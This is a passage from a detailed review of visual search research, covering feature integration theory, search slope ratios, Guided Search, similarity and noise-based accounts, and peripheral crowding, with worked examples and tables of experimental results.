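The ratio in the difficult search was only 1.7, however, and this search also had many misses in the largest displays. Both results would make sense if people sometimes gave up before checking every item. The fitted line also implies that people took about 3.8 seconds to answer "absent" with 36 items. At a typical quarter of a second per fixation, they could have looked at about 15 places in that time, so it is hard to attribute the whole slope to movements of attention.

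Experiment III tested an explanation based on similarity. A green T shares its colour or its shape with every distractor, while a blue letter or an S shares a property with only half of them. Treisman and Gelade reproduced this arrangement with black ellipses that differed only in size. The distractors came in two sizes, and the target was between them in size, larger than both or smaller than both. The medium target resembled every distractor, as the green T did, but finding it required no binding.

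The search for ellipses was slow, sometimes taking three seconds, and the medium target took longer to find on average than the conjunctions in Experiment I. But each added ellipse increased response time by less than the one before, so the rise was not linear, and times for the medium target fell between those for the other two. Resemblance to every distractor therefore does not produce the conjunction pattern by itself.

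Treisman and Gelade's explanation was that people had to look near an ellipse to judge its size, but could judge several ellipses in one fixation. Larger displays were denser, so each fixation took in more ellipses and the curve flattened. This is plausible, but it means that a search can be slow, and become slower as items are added, even when the observer processes many items at once. Such a search can then be distinguished from an item-by-item scan only by whether search time rises in a straight line with the number of items.

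Experiment IV tested letters, which are so familiar that people might perceive each one as a unit. A P and the tail of a Q together contain the parts of an R. If letters consist of separate features, people searching for an R among Ps and Qs have to bind those features. People searching among Ps and Bs do not, even though earlier studies had found that people confuse R with B about ten times as often as with Q. Treisman and Gelade made the same comparison between searches for a T among Is and Zs and among Is and Ys. They also tested a T among Ps and Qs to check whether two very different distractors were enough to slow the search.

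| Target and distractors | Binding required by the theory | Slope, target present (ms per item) | Slope, target absent (ms per item) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R among Ps and Qs | Yes | 27.2 | 52.1 | 1.9 |
| T among Is and Zs | Yes | 12.2 | 34.7 | 2.8 |
| R among Ps and Bs | No | 9.7 | 40.5 | 4.2 |
| T among Is and Ys | No | 5.3 | 18.1 | 3.4 |
| T among Ps and Qs | No | 4.9 | 20.5 | 4.2 |

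When all the distractors were the same letter, the order reversed, and people found an R faster among Qs than among Bs and a T faster among Zs than among Ys. Similarity between single letters can't easily explain why a Q slowed the search more than a B only when there were also Ps to supply the rest of an R.

Treisman and Gelade averaged the two conjunction searches and reported a slope ratio close to 2, but the separate ratios were 1.9 and 2.8. They also changed the instructions partway through because two early participants had not settled on a consistent strategy. They told those two and everyone after them to search for a distinctive feature whenever there was one, so some of the difference between the conditions may come from the instructions.

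### Deciding that the target is absent

If people can detect a blue letter from activity in one feature map, they should be able to tell from a lack of activity that there is no blue letter, so search time shouldn't rise with the number of items when the target is absent either. In Experiment I, however, the slope for absent feature targets was more than a third of the slope for absent conjunction targets, even though Treisman and Gelade doubted that people were checking items one by one in the feature search.

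People can sometimes report quickly that a target is absent. Pop-out alone cannot explain this, as *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* points out, because nothing in the display pops out. When people look for an orange item among red and green ones, the number of distractors makes almost no difference to search time, whether or not the orange item is there. The slope was also nearly flat when Treisman and Souther's participants reported that no circle had a line through it. The steeper slope in Experiment I may partly reflect the need to rule out two targets, a blue letter and an S.

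*Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) describes more recent models in which an observer stops looking and answers "absent" on reaching a quitting threshold, and adjusts the threshold after learning of a miss. If these models are right, the target-absent slope depends on how cautious people are as well as on how fast they search. The ratio of the target-absent slope to the target-present slope would be exactly 2 only if people stopped after checking every item once.

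Ward and McClelland (1989), in *Conjunctive Search for One and Two Identical Targets*, found a way to test the assumption that people check everything. They compared the scan to drawing balls from an urn without putting any back. If a display of N items contains t targets and the observer has to find g of them, the expected number of checks is

g(N + 1) / (t + 1)

The observer inspects an average of (N + 1)/2 items to find a single target in a display of N items. With two targets, the average falls to (N + 1)/3 if finding either one is enough, and rises to 2(N + 1)/3 if the observer has to find both.

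Twenty-five students searched for a magenta N among green Ns and magenta Os. In the standard version, Ward and McClelland closely reproduced the original slope ratio, with slopes of 11.4 and 25.6 milliseconds per item. They then changed the number of targets:

| Possible numbers of targets | Answer "present" if there are | Slope for "present" (ms per item) | Slope for "absent" (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|---|
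| 0 or 1 | 1 | 11.4 | 25.6 |
| 0 or 2 | 2, but finding one is enough | 8.3 | 13.4 |
| 1 or 2 | 2 | 16.9 | 36.4 |

The slopes for "present" were close to the predicted proportions. The slopes for "absent" should have been the same in all three versions, because the observer always has to check every item, or all but one, before ruling out the required number of targets. Instead, the steepest was almost three times the shallowest. Observers giving up early might explain the shallow slope but not the steep one.

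Response times in this experiment also varied more when the target was absent, the opposite of what Treisman and Gelade had found and of what the serial model most naturally predicts. Ward and McClelland suggested that the hand-drawn cards used in 1980 had less contrast than a computer screen, which would have made the targets harder to identify. But Treisman told them she had found the same reversed pattern in unpublished experiments, so the original result was not reliable support for a serial scan.

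### Displays of eight items or fewer

Treisman and Gelade used only four set sizes in each search experiment. In Experiment I, two were below 15, and one of those was a single item, which requires no search. Pashler (1987), in *Detecting conjunctions of color and form*, examined small displays more closely. When 16 students searched for a green T among 2, 4 or 8 items, the slopes were 13.1 milliseconds per item when the target was present and 13.9 when it was absent. Only two of the 16 had a target-absent slope at least twice their target-present slope.

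People might search differently if they never see a large display, so Pashler next mixed displays of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 items. The table gives the slopes in milliseconds per item:

| Target and distractors | 2–8 items, present | 2–8 items, absent | 8–24 items, present | 8–24 items, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green T among green Os and red Ts | 13.3 | 16.4 | 11.7 | 24.3 |
| Red O among red Ls and green Os | 13.2 | 19.4 | 11.5 | 29.2 |

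The ratio was between 1.2 and 1.5 in the small displays and above 2 in the larger ones. Yet a single straight line through all five set sizes accounted for over 99 per cent of the variance, and the overall ratios were 1.9 and 2.3. Anyone applying Treisman and Gelade's criteria to the whole range would have concluded that the search was serial and self-terminating. A near-perfect linear fit is evidently a weak test of serial search when response times rise so regularly.

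A ratio of 1 would also result if people checked every item in a small display even after finding the target, as Michael Houck and James Hoffman suggested in 1986. To test this, Pashler put a second target in some displays. People answered faster with two targets than with one, by 33 milliseconds in displays of 4 items and 49 milliseconds in displays of 8. If they had been checking every item, replacing a distractor with a target could have saved at most the time needed to check that distractor, about 12 milliseconds. So they were probably stopping before they had checked every item.

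The faster answers don't show whether people searched one item at a time, though. As White, Palmer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative effects of redundant targets*, both serial and parallel search predict faster answers when a second target replaces a distractor. Comparing two targets with one target shown alone is more informative. A serial scan then predicts no gain from the second target, or even slower correct answers if the observer sometimes mistakes the first target for a distractor and has to go on to the second.

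Pashler proposed that people search in clumps of up to about eight items. They process the items in a clump together, taking somewhat longer for each extra item, and move on to the next clump if they have not found the target. Small displays fit into one clump, so the slopes for present and absent targets can be similar. In larger displays people search the clumps one after another and, on average, find the target about halfway through, so the slopes return to the 2:1 ratio. Using the slopes from small displays and one response time from a larger one, Pashler estimated that moving to a new clump took 76 milliseconds. The model then predicted the three remaining times as 821, 926 and 1,122 milliseconds, and the measured times were 822, 938 and 1,140. Pashler put little weight on this fit and called details such as the clump size arbitrary.

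*Parallel or clump-wise serial?* (Duncan and Theeuwes, 2026) revives a similar idea. Forty people looked for a particular shape among other shapes and reported whether a dot inside it was on the left or the right. Some displays contained two targets, whose dots could call for the same answer or opposite ones. Opposite dots slowed people down when there were six items but not when there were ten, which suggests that people sometimes processed both targets at once in the smaller displays. The difference between the two set sizes was only just statistically significant, and this was not a conjunction search like Pashler's. The result still suggests that the same person may search in a more parallel or more serial way depending on the number of items.

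Clumps could correspond to eye fixations, although Pashler doubted that eye movements explained the pattern. Kieras and Meyer simulated a search for a 2 among 5s in which the eyes moved but attention did not shift separately. When the simulated eye could identify few items beyond the one it was looking at, the slope ratio was 2.1. As it could identify more items in each fixation, the ratio rose to 2.7 and then to 9.8. In this simulation, a 2:1 ratio indicates that the eye identifies roughly one item per fixation. It does not show whether attention moves between items while the eyes are still.

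### From the ratio back to the scan

A serial scan implies a 2:1 ratio. Treisman and Gelade needed to infer the scan from the ratio, which is valid only if no other process produces the same ratio.

Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, traced the problem to Sternberg's memory experiments. Sternberg had excluded parallel models in which the number of items doesn't affect how long each one takes. Such models predict a curve that flattens as items are added, because the observer waits for the slowest item and each added item lengthens that wait by less than the one before. But he had not excluded parallel models in which items compete for limited capacity, and some of these predict straight lines, including lines with a 2:1 slope ratio. A rising straight line is therefore evidence of limited capacity, which may come from serial processing, parallel processing or a mixture of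 the two.

Treisman defended the serial interpretation partly by arguing that it was simpler. Townsend replied that simplicity could favour the parallel interpretation instead. When practice makes a steep slope nearly flat, it is simpler to suppose that a parallel process has gained capacity than that a parallel process has replaced a serial one.

Townsend also pointed out that a flat slope is good evidence for parallel processing, because a scan that spends the same time on every item cannot produce one, but that a steep slope is much weaker evidence for a scan. Researchers had mostly overlooked this asymmetry. By this reasoning, the slope of 3.1 milliseconds per item in Experiment I supports Treisman and Gelade's claim about features better than the slopes of 28.7 and 67.1 support their claim about conjunctions.

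## Why many conjunction searches are faster than the theory predicted

During the 1980s, several laboratories reported conjunction searches that were too fast to be a scan of every item. The results suggested that people looking for a red vertical bar can do something very close to selecting all the red bars at once and searching only those. Treisman and Gelade had rejected the idea that observers might search this way.

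### Searching part of the display

Egeth, Virzi and Garbart (1984), in *Searching for conjunctively defined targets*, found a weakness in the usual design, in which larger displays contain more of both kinds of distractor. If an observer looks for a red O among black Os and red Ns, response time will rise with set size whether the observer checks every letter or only the Os.

Egeth and colleagues varied the numbers of O and N distractors separately in two experiments with 24 students. Students told to search only the Os found the red O without searching the Ns. Egeth and colleagues suggested that when one kind of distractor greatly outnumbers the other, people reject the larger group all at once as background. Their result is less informative about displays with equal numbers of each distractor, which most conjunction experiments use.

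Nakayama and Silverman (1986), in *Serial and parallel processing of visual feature conjunctions*, used stereoscopic displays, which show each eye a slightly different picture so that some items look nearer than others. People could search in parallel for a target with a unique combination of depth and colour, or of depth and motion, but they needed a serial search for combinations of colour and motion. One possible explanation for the depth results is that people can attend to everything at one depth and ignore the rest, which turns the task into a feature search. Two years later, Peter McLeod, Jon Driver and Jennie Crisp found that people could also search in parallel for a moving X among moving Os and stationary Xs.

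In 1989, Jeremy Wolfe, Kyle Cave and Susan Franzel found that fast conjunction searches were not limited to depth and motion. They tested combinations of colour with form, orientation and size, and many of their participants, without any practice, had slopes too shallow for a serial self-terminating search. Participants did even better when a combination of three features, colour, size and form, defined the target, and in some of these searches set size made no difference. This is a serious problem for feature integration theory, which predicts that joining three features should take at least as long as joining two.

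Pashler's slopes for a green T in larger displays raise the same problem. Their ratio is close to 2, but a scan of the whole display would have to check a letter about every 24 milliseconds, or more than 40 a second, to produce them. If people checked only the green letters, which made up half the display, they would need to check about 20 a second.

### How guidance changes a search slope

Wolfe, Cave and Franzel proposed a model called Guided Search, in which people use preattentive information to direct attention to likely targets first. Wolfe (2021) explains this guidance in *Guided Search 6.0* with the search for a 2 among 5s. No simple feature shows where the 2 is, and response time increases by 43 milliseconds per item when the 2 is present and 95 when it is absent.

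Now suppose that half the digits are purple and half are green, and that the observer knows the 2 is purple. The observer can ignore the green digits. The table shows the search time when the 2 is present, leaving out the intercept:

| Digits in the display | Purple digits | Search time if the colour is unknown (ms) | Search time if the colour is known (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 258 | 129 |
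| 12 | 6 | 516 | 258 |
| 18 | 9 | 774 | 387 |

Each purple digit still adds 43 milliseconds, but only half the added digits are purple, so the slope falls to 21.5 milliseconds per displayed digit. More generally, if a proportion p of the items have the target's colour and an unguided search has a slope of s, perfect guidance by colour gives a slope of p × s. If a quarter of the digits were purple, the slope would be about 11 milliseconds per digit.

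If the experimenter kept the number of purple digits at five and added only green ones, the slope would be zero, even though the observer would still have to search the five purple digits. A flat slope therefore shows that people can reject the added items in parallel, but not necessarily that the target pops out.

In a conjunction search, both of the target's features can guide attention. Suppose the target is a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical bars, and each bar gets one point for being red and one for being vertical. The target scores 2 and each distractor scores 1. If attention always went to the highest score, it would go straight to the target, and the search would be as fast as a feature search. In Guided Search, however, the signals are noisy, so a distractor sometimes scores higher than the target and the observer checks it first. A third feature can help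 by widening the gap. If each distractor shares only one of the target's three features, the target scores 3 and each distractor scores 1.

This removes the sharp division between parallel and serial searches. Most conjunction searches fall between pop-out searches, where attention always goes to the target first, and searches like finding a 2 among 5s, where nothing guides attention to the target.

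### Inhibition and similarity

Treisman accepted that conjunction search could be fast and revised her theory. In 1990, she and Sharon Sato proposed that the maps for the distractors' features inhibit the corresponding locations on the master map. If the target were a red vertical bar, the green map would inhibit the locations of the green bars and the horizontal map those of the horizontal bars, leaving only the target's location uninhibited. Attention would still have to join the target's features, but it would have far fewer locations to check. Treisman and Sato found that colour, size, orientation and direction of motion made separate, additive contributions to the speed of conjunction search, as expected if each map works independently.

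In a display of red and green bars, inhibiting green should produce much the same search times as favouring red. Experiments designed to separate the two have given mixed results. Wolfe cites two studies from 1995 in which people could not suppress a group of items by the feature that defined it. In a later study, repeating the target's features from one trial to the next had a much larger effect than repeating the distractors' features. More recent work suggests that people do learn to inhibit distractors, but that inhibition may take longer to establish. Inhibition probably contributes to guidance, but the evidence does not favour it as the whole explanation.

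The revised theory is less well known than the original. Wolfe recalls that Treisman was annoyed at being criticised for positions she no longer held, and notes that textbooks still present the simple two-stage theory.

Duncan and Humphreys (1989), in *Visual search and stimulus similarity*, broke more completely with the theory by rejecting its distinctions between feature and conjunction searches and between parallel and serial searches. In their account, the difficulty of any search depends on similarity, increasing as the target becomes more like the distractors and as the distractors become less like one another.

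They explained these effects by competition. A parallel stage first describes the items and groups similar ones. The items then compete for access to awareness and action, and each gains weight according to how well it matches a description of the target. Items in the same group tend to gain or lose weight together, so when the observer suppresses one green bar among many, the suppression can spread to the others.

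The three standard tasks then differ in degree. A red bar among green ones is easy to find because it differs from the distractors, which are all alike. In a conjunction search, every distractor shares a feature with the target, and the two kinds of distractor differ from each other. In a spatial-configuration search for a 2 among 5s, the distractors are all alike but closely resemble the target.

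Similarity may also explain why people found an R more slowly among Ps and Qs than among Ps and Bs, a result that Treisman and Gelade attributed to binding. A P looks more like a B than like a Q, so the Ps and Qs were more varied distractors, and that alone could have slowed the search.

The difficulty with this theory is measuring similarity. For example, an observer might search for a line tilted 10 degrees to the left of vertical among lines tilted 50 degrees to the left and 50 degrees to the right. Rotating the whole display 20 degrees to the right makes the target harder to find, even though the angles between it and the distractors stay the same. Wolfe explains that the target was the only steep line in the first display but is merely the steepest in the second, where some distractors are only 30 degrees from vertical. To calculate the relevant similarity, an experimenter therefore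 has to know how the visual system groups orientations into categories, as well as the angles between the lines.

Spacing also affects search speed. Orange squares stand out more among yellow ones when the squares are close together. Adding distractors to a fixed area brings them closer to the target, which can speed up the search more than the extra items slow it down, making the search slope negative.

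### The priority map

Guided Search 6.0 keeps feature integration theory's preattentive features and its claim that attention binds features together. The main addition is a priority map, which combines several sources of information into one estimate of where to attend next. Attention goes to the most active location on the map and moves to another if the item there is a distractor.

Wolfe distinguishes five sources of guidance:

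| Source | What raises an item's priority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down features | It has a property the observer is looking for | Yellow, curved items when someone wants a banana |
| Bottom-up salience | It differs from its neighbours | A lone blue item, even when the observer is looking for orange |
| History | It resembles something the observer recently attended to | A red target that follows another red target |
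| Value | The observer has learned to associate its features with a reward | A red item, if red items have earned money |
| Scene | It is in a likely place | A white patch in a field rather than in the sky, when someone is looking for a sheep |

The first two were already part of earlier versions. Wolfe calls the division into five somewhat arbitrary, and one could just as well treat history and value as a single source.

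A faster response is not enough to show that something guides attention. A reward might help people press the key sooner once they have found the target, which would lower the intercept without changing the slope. Joonyeol Lee and Sarah Shomstein varied set size in 2013 and found that rewards made the slope shallower, which suggests an effect on the search itself. Researchers have a similar dispute about contextual cueing, in which people respond faster to arrangements they have seen before without realising that the arrangements repeat. Most think that the familiar arrangement guides attention to the target, but part of the benefit may come from a faster response once the target is found.

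Scenes guide search much more than history or value do. People can grasp the rough layout of a scene from an exposure of 100 milliseconds or less and use it to rule out large areas. With more time, they can use one object to find another, such as looking for the sink to find a toothbrush. People get no such help from a display of scattered letters, so search slopes measured in the laboratory leave out much of the guidance they have in everyday life.

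The priority map also changes during a search. Guidance by colour takes 200 to 300 milliseconds to become fully effective, while the effect of bottom-up salience may soon fade. Even feature searches do not have perfectly flat slopes. Alejandro Lleras and colleagues found that response time rises with the logarithm of set size, so each doubling of the number of items adds about the same amount of time. They suggest that people compare all the items with the target in parallel, and that rejecting all the distractors takes longer when there are more of them.

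### Guidance by single features or by combinations

In Guided Search 6.0, an observer looking for a particular banana holds two descriptions of it. A guiding template in working memory contains rough properties, such as yellow and curved, and directs attention to likely items. A more exact target template in long-term memory lets the observer decide whether the selected item is the right banana. Since people can remember which colour goes with which shape, the guiding template might also contain combinations of colour and shape. The priority map could then favour blue squares without favouring blue circles.

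Electrical recordings from the scalp suggest that colour and shape attract attention independently at first. About 200 milliseconds after a display appears, the brain produces a response called the N2pc on the side opposite an item that has attracted attention. Martin Eimer and Anna Grubert asked people to look for a target such as a blue square, and found that blue circles and yellow squares also produced an N2pc. At first, the response to the target equalled the sum of the responses to these two partial matches, as one would expect if the two features acted independently. After about 250 milliseconds it became larger than the sum, which suggests that the brain was now registering the combination.

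With only one target to remember, however, people had little reason to store a combination. Wang, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *The Guidance of Attentional Selectivity in Visual Search Is Always Feature‐Based*, gave them a stronger reason by having them look for either one or two possible targets. Each target was defined by a colour or a shape in some tasks, and by a combination of the two in another. If the template holds whole combinations, adding a second target should impair search equally in every task, because it adds one object. The impairment should be greater in the combination task if the template holds single features, because the second target then adds two features.

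Wang and colleagues found that adding a second target impaired search much more in the conjunction task. They also found a larger effect on the N2pc and on another brain response that grows with the number of templates people hold in working memory. They concluded that guidance always uses single features, even when using whole combinations would reduce the load on memory.

Searching by single features would also make this task confusing. Someone looking for either a blue square or a red circle would hold blue, red, square and circle in mind, so a red square would match on both colour and shape without being a target.

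The word "always" may be too strong for an experiment on colour and shape with at most two possible targets. Two combinations might also be harder to remember than two colours even if people store each combination as a unit. But the earlier N2pc results support the same conclusion and do not depend on a second target.

### Why several items must be in process at once

Wolfe uses search slopes to estimate that attention selects about 20 items a second. Suppose a search for a T among Ls has a slope of 30 milliseconds per item when the T is present. If people check about half the items before finding it, they select a new item every 60 milliseconds, or about 17 a second.

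Recognising an object takes much longer. Wolfe cites estimates of 150 to 300 milliseconds, and even studies of "ultra-rapid" recognition suggest 125 to 150. At 20 selections a second, a new item enters every 50 milliseconds. The average number of items in process is the rate at which they enter multiplied by the time each one takes:

20 items per second × 0.15 seconds = 3 items

20 items per second × 0.30 seconds = 6 items

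So people must be recognising three to six items at once. If they had to finish recognising one item before selecting the next, ten items would take at least 1,500 milliseconds. If they instead select a new item every 50 milliseconds and each takes 150 to recognise, they select the tenth after 450 milliseconds and finish recognising it after 600. Each further item adds only 50 milliseconds, so the slope reflects the interval between selections, not how long each item takes to recognise.

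Wolfe compares this process to a carwash, where cars enter one at a time but several can be inside at once. Observers select items one at a time, but the recognition of different items overlaps. Evidence about each item builds up until the observer can accept the item as a target or reject it. Some items take longer than others, so one selected later can finish first.

The exact rate depends on whether people remember which items they have rejected. In 1998, Todd Horowitz and Wolfe moved all the items to new places every 100 milliseconds during a search, so people could not keep track of rejected locations. The target-present slopes did not change. They concluded that visual search has no memory, which Wolfe now considers probably too strong. In Guided Search 6.0, he assumes that people avoid returning to the last four to six items.

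In the search for a 2 among 5s, the selection rate implied by the target-present slope of 43 milliseconds per item depends on how much people remember. If they never return to a rejected digit, they select one every 86 milliseconds, or about 12 a second. If they choose at random each time, with no memory of what they have checked, they need twice as many selections on average in a large display, so they must select one every 43 milliseconds, or about 23 a second. Without a full record of what people have checked, the model also needs a separate signal for giving up.

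No instrument can track attention the way an eye tracker follows the eyes, so the evidence for 20 separate selections a second is indirect. Timothy Buschman and Earl Miller reported in 2009 that monkeys shifted attention about every 40 milliseconds during a search, in step with rhythmic brain activity at about 25 cycles a second. This supports a fast series of selections but does not show that people select exactly one item at a time. Selecting two items at once would produce nearly the same response times. Wolfe accepts this and considers it "essentially fruitless" to try to classify visual search as either serial or parallel.

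### Which properties guide attention

In a 2017 review, Wolfe and Horowitz considered it beyond doubt that colour, motion, orientation and size guide attention. They thought that several other properties probably do too, including flicker, depth, curvature, the ends of lines and some aspects of shape. According to Wolfe, the type of intersection between lines and the material of a surface do not guide attention, though both are plausible candidates. The steep slopes in the search for a patch of plastic among patches of stone fit his claim about material.

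A property can guide attention in one search but not in another. Orientation helps people find a conjunction of colour and orientation, but in some experiments by Johan Hulleman and colleagues it did not help and even made the search less efficient.

Guidance also uses much coarser information than people can see when they attend to an item. People can detect that a line is half a degree away from vertical, but a line has to differ from its neighbours by roughly 10 to 15 degrees, depending on the display, to attract attention. So testing whether people can see a difference in a single item doesn't show whether that difference will guide search.

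Guidance can depend on relations between colours as well as on particular colours. An observer searching for an orange target can look for the redder item when the distractors are yellow, or the yellower item when they are red. When there are both red and yellow distractors, neither rule works and the search is noticeably harder, though attention still goes to orange items to some extent.

Shape is harder to describe. Corbin Cunningham and Wolfe asked people to search for any of several animals among other objects. People did not attend to coins or flags, presumably because no animal is so circular or so rectangular. They did attend to clothing, perhaps because crumpled laundry has a roughly animal-like outline. But searching for one particular object among varied objects seems as unguided as searching for a 2 among 5s.

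Even the colour that guides attention differs slightly from the colour people normally perceive. The light an object sends to the eye depends on both its surface and the lighting, and people partly correct for the lighting when they judge the surface. *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* tests whether this correction happens before attention selects an item. Each item in the search display was a computer-generated room with a dragon in the middle, seen through a coloured filter. Two dragons could therefore send the same light to the eye despite having different surfaces, or different light despite having the same surface.

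When participants searched for a dragon by the light it sent to the eye, the search was fast and nearly parallel. When they searched by the colour of its surface, it was slow and looked serial. In a separate task, the same participants had distinguished differences of this size almost perfectly in both surface colour and light, so an inability to see the difference does not fully explain the slow search. People may need attention to separate a surface's colour from its lighting, much as feature integration theory says they need it to join colour and shape. However, the experiment used different filters for different items. Under uniform lighting, the light from each object would vary with its surface and could guide attention to the right surface without any correction for the lighting.

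## Explanations without item-by-item binding

Guided Search still relies on attention to bind each item's features, but many researchers think conjunction search is slow for reasons that have little to do with binding. Some point to noise in the brain, which makes errors more likely in larger displays even if people process all the items at once. Others point to poor vision away from the centre of gaze and the eye movements people make to compensate.

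### Noise and the maximum rule

An observer with unlimited capacity can process every item in a display at the same time, and each one as well as if it were alone. Even this observer would be less accurate at larger set sizes. Nerve cells fire irregularly, so the brain's response to an item varies from one glimpse to the next, and sometimes a distractor looks more like the target than the target does. This happens more often when there are more distractors.

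Signal detection theory shows how large the effect is. Each item produces its own amount of evidence, and the observer answers "present" if the largest amount exceeds a cut-off. This is the maximum rule, which *Concurrent evaluation of independently cued features during perceptual decisions and saccadic targeting* applies to displays of up to four items. Measure the evidence in standard deviations, with distractors averaging 0 and the target averaging d′. Here c is the cut-off on this scale, so it is measured from the distractors' average and not from the midpoint. The function Φ gives the proportion of a normal curve below a given point. One distractor stays below the cut-off with probability Φ(c), and N independent distractors all stay below it with probability Φ(c)^N. The observer makes a false alarm if at least one of them exceeds it:

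F = 1 − Φ(c)^N

If one of the N items is the target, the observer misses it only when the target and the other N − 1 items all stay below the cut-off. The hit rate is therefore

H = 1 − Φ(c − d′) × Φ(c)^(N−1)

If d′ is 3, the best cut-off for one item is 1.5, and the observer answers correctly 93 per cent of the time. With 16 items and the same cut-off, the observer would report a target in 67 per cent of the displays that had none. Raising the cut-off to about 2.3 reduces false alarms to about 15 per cent, but hits fall to 78 per cent. Accuracy is then 82 per cent, the best any cut-off can achieve with 16 items, even though the observer sees each item as clearly as when there was only one.

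Noise can lengthen response times too, because an observer who waits longer can collect more evidence about each item. In *Competitive guided search*, Moran, Zehetleitner and colleagues explain why parallel models need people to become more cautious as set size grows. If people always required the same amount of evidence, hits and false alarms would both increase with set size, but in most experiments misses increase and false alarms hardly change. A steep search slope could therefore come from greater caution rather than from examining items one at a time. The drawback of this explanation is that people would have to judge the size of each display almost at once and adjust their caution to match.

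Capacity may also be limited, as in Townsend's parallel models, where people process all the items at once but share a fixed resource among them. If that resource is a fixed number of measurements divided equally among N items, each item gets 1/N of them and the noise in its average grows by a factor of √N. Its d′ then falls from 3 for a single item to 3/√N, which is 1.5 with four items and 0.75 with 16.

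### Why conjunctions suffer more from noise

Eckstein (1998) used the same approach to explain why conjunctions are harder to find than single features. The target was a high-contrast diagonal ellipse among high-contrast vertical ellipses and low-contrast diagonal ones. In Eckstein's model, each ellipse produces one noisy response for contrast and another for orientation, and the observer averages the two. The target and a vertical distractor differ only in orientation, so averaging halves the difference between their mean responses. It reduces the standard deviation only by a factor of √2, because the noise in the two responses is independent. The d′ for the conjunction is therefore the d′ for the single feature divided by √2. A d′ of 3 would fall to about 2.1.

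The table shows the best possible accuracy under the maximum rule, in per cent, when half the displays contain a target:

| Items | Feature, unlimited capacity | Conjunction, unlimited capacity | Feature, shared capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 86 | 93 |
| 4 | 88 | 77 | 68 |
| 16 | 82 | 69 | 53 |

With unlimited capacity, going from one item to 16 hurts performance about 1.5 times as much in the conjunction search as in the feature search. Sharing capacity hurts performance far more than either of these effects.

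Eckstein tested the model on three observers, including himself. Every display had 12 ellipses on a circle around the fixation point, and black boxes marked the ones that might be the target. Eckstein could therefore vary the set size without changing the ellipses' spacing or their distance from the fixation point. On each trial, two displays appeared in turn for 100 milliseconds each, and the observer chose the one that had contained the target. Eckstein adjusted the differences in contrast and orientation until each observer was about 95 per cent correct in the feature searches with 12 items, then used the same differences in the conjunction search.

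Accuracy was lower in the conjunction search and fell more steeply with set size. The noise model fitted each observer's results in all the searches with just two adjustable numbers. Eckstein also fitted a serial model, in which the observer processes a certain number of items perfectly before the display disappears after a tenth of a second, and learns nothing about the rest. This model predicted too small a loss of accuracy with four items and too large a loss with 12, and Eckstein could reject it for all three observers. A hybrid model with both noise and a serial limit fitted best when the limit was 12 items for two observers and 11 for the third, which is so high that the limit explains almost nothing about the results.

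Another test holds accuracy fixed and measures how much more the target has to differ from the distractors as set size increases. *Set-size effects for sampled shapes* compares the predictions as slopes on logarithmic scales. Noise alone predicts a slope of roughly 0.20 to 0.35, and limited capacity predicts a slope of 1. If the set size doubles, the target has to differ by 19 per cent more with a slope of 0.25, and by twice as much with a slope of 1. John Palmer, Misha Pavel and their colleagues measured slopes of 0.23 and 0.37 for simple judgements of orientation, close to the prediction from noise. But *Set-size effects for sampled shapes* also reports a slope of 1.1 for patterns with randomly oriented elements. *The psychophysics of visual search* (2000) concludes that search requires neither limited capacity nor serial processing, but limits this conclusion to simple search.

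These experiments used brief displays, and people might take in a brief display all at once but scan one that stays in view. In 1999 Brian McElree and Marisa Carrasco had people respond at a signal that came at varying times after the display appeared. This method shows how accuracy grows with time, so it can measure separately how much people eventually learn about the display and how quickly they learn it. McElree and Carrasco concluded that people search in parallel for conjunctions as well as for features.

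Eckstein's model also leaves part of the binding problem unsolved. To average its responses to an ellipse's contrast and orientation, the brain has to match the two responses that came from the same ellipse. The model assumes that the brain can do this everywhere at once, which contradicts feature integration theory. The model's good fit is evidence that people don't pair the responses one item at a time, but it doesn't explain how they pair them.

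### Crowding and summary statistics

The maximum rule treats the items as independent, but in peripheral vision neighbouring items crowd one another. Crowding typically begins when two objects are closer together than about half their distance from the centre of gaze. A letter 10 degrees from the centre can therefore become unreadable if other letters are within 5 degrees of it.

Kieras and Meyer simulated typical displays to estimate how much crowding increases with set size. With the eyes on the central point, each item had an average of 0.1 neighbours close enough to crowd it in displays of 3 items, and 1.1 in displays of 18. *A major role for retrieval and/or comparison in the set-size effects* mentions evidence of crowding in a search with only eight items.

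Eckstein's displays avoided this confound because all 12 ellipses were always on the screen. But the ellipses were 1.9 degrees apart and 4.9 degrees from the fixation point, close enough to crowd each other by the usual rule. Crowding can't explain why accuracy fell as Eckstein marked more ellipses, but it may have contributed to the lower accuracy for conjunctions, whose distractors were more varied.

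In *Visual Attention in Crisis*, Rosenholtz explains crowding as data compression. Peripheral vision divides the scene into overlapping regions, which get larger with distance from the centre of gaze. For each region it keeps a rich set of summary statistics, such as how strongly responses to different orientations and sizes of detail are correlated, but not the exact arrangement. A person may therefore see the right strokes of a crowded word in the wrong places.

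Rosenholtz and colleagues turned this idea into a computer program, the Texture Tiling Model. It measures the statistics of an image and generates new images that have the same statistics but are otherwise random. Anything visible in all of them should be available to peripheral vision. When the original is a patch of bars with one tilted differently from the rest, the generated images also contain a uniquely tilted bar. But a patch of white horizontal and black vertical bars can yield an image with a white vertical bar, the search target, even though the patch had none. In a search for a T among Ls, an image generated from a patch with a T had no clear T, while one generated from a patch of Ls had several.

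In 2012 Rosenholtz and colleagues used such images to predict search difficulty. People looked at images generated from patches with and without a target and judged which kind of patch each image came from. Search was harder for the combinations of target and distractors that made this judgement harder. This accounted for easy feature search, difficult conjunction search and difficult search for a T among Ls, the results that had originally supported feature integration theory. People could study each image, so their difficulty in judging it came from information missing from the image and not from a shortage of attention.

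Feature integration theory would attribute seeing a white vertical bar that isn't there to a lack of attention. In Rosenholtz's account, the statistics for that region don't precisely specify which colour went with which orientation, so the observer has to look at the bars more directly to tell.

Rosenholtz also uses peripheral vision to explain why two standard tests of attention, dual-task experiments and visual search, disagree. In a dual-task experiment, people do one task at the centre of gaze and another in the periphery. Researchers have inferred that the peripheral task needs no attention if people do it nearly as well as when it is their only task. By this test, recognising a type of scene needs no attention, yet searching for one scene among others is difficult. Rosenholtz points out that the search display is far more cluttered. A conjunction is also much easier to perceive in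 a sparse dual-task display, where nothing crowds it. If she is right, both experiments mostly measure what people can see in the periphery.

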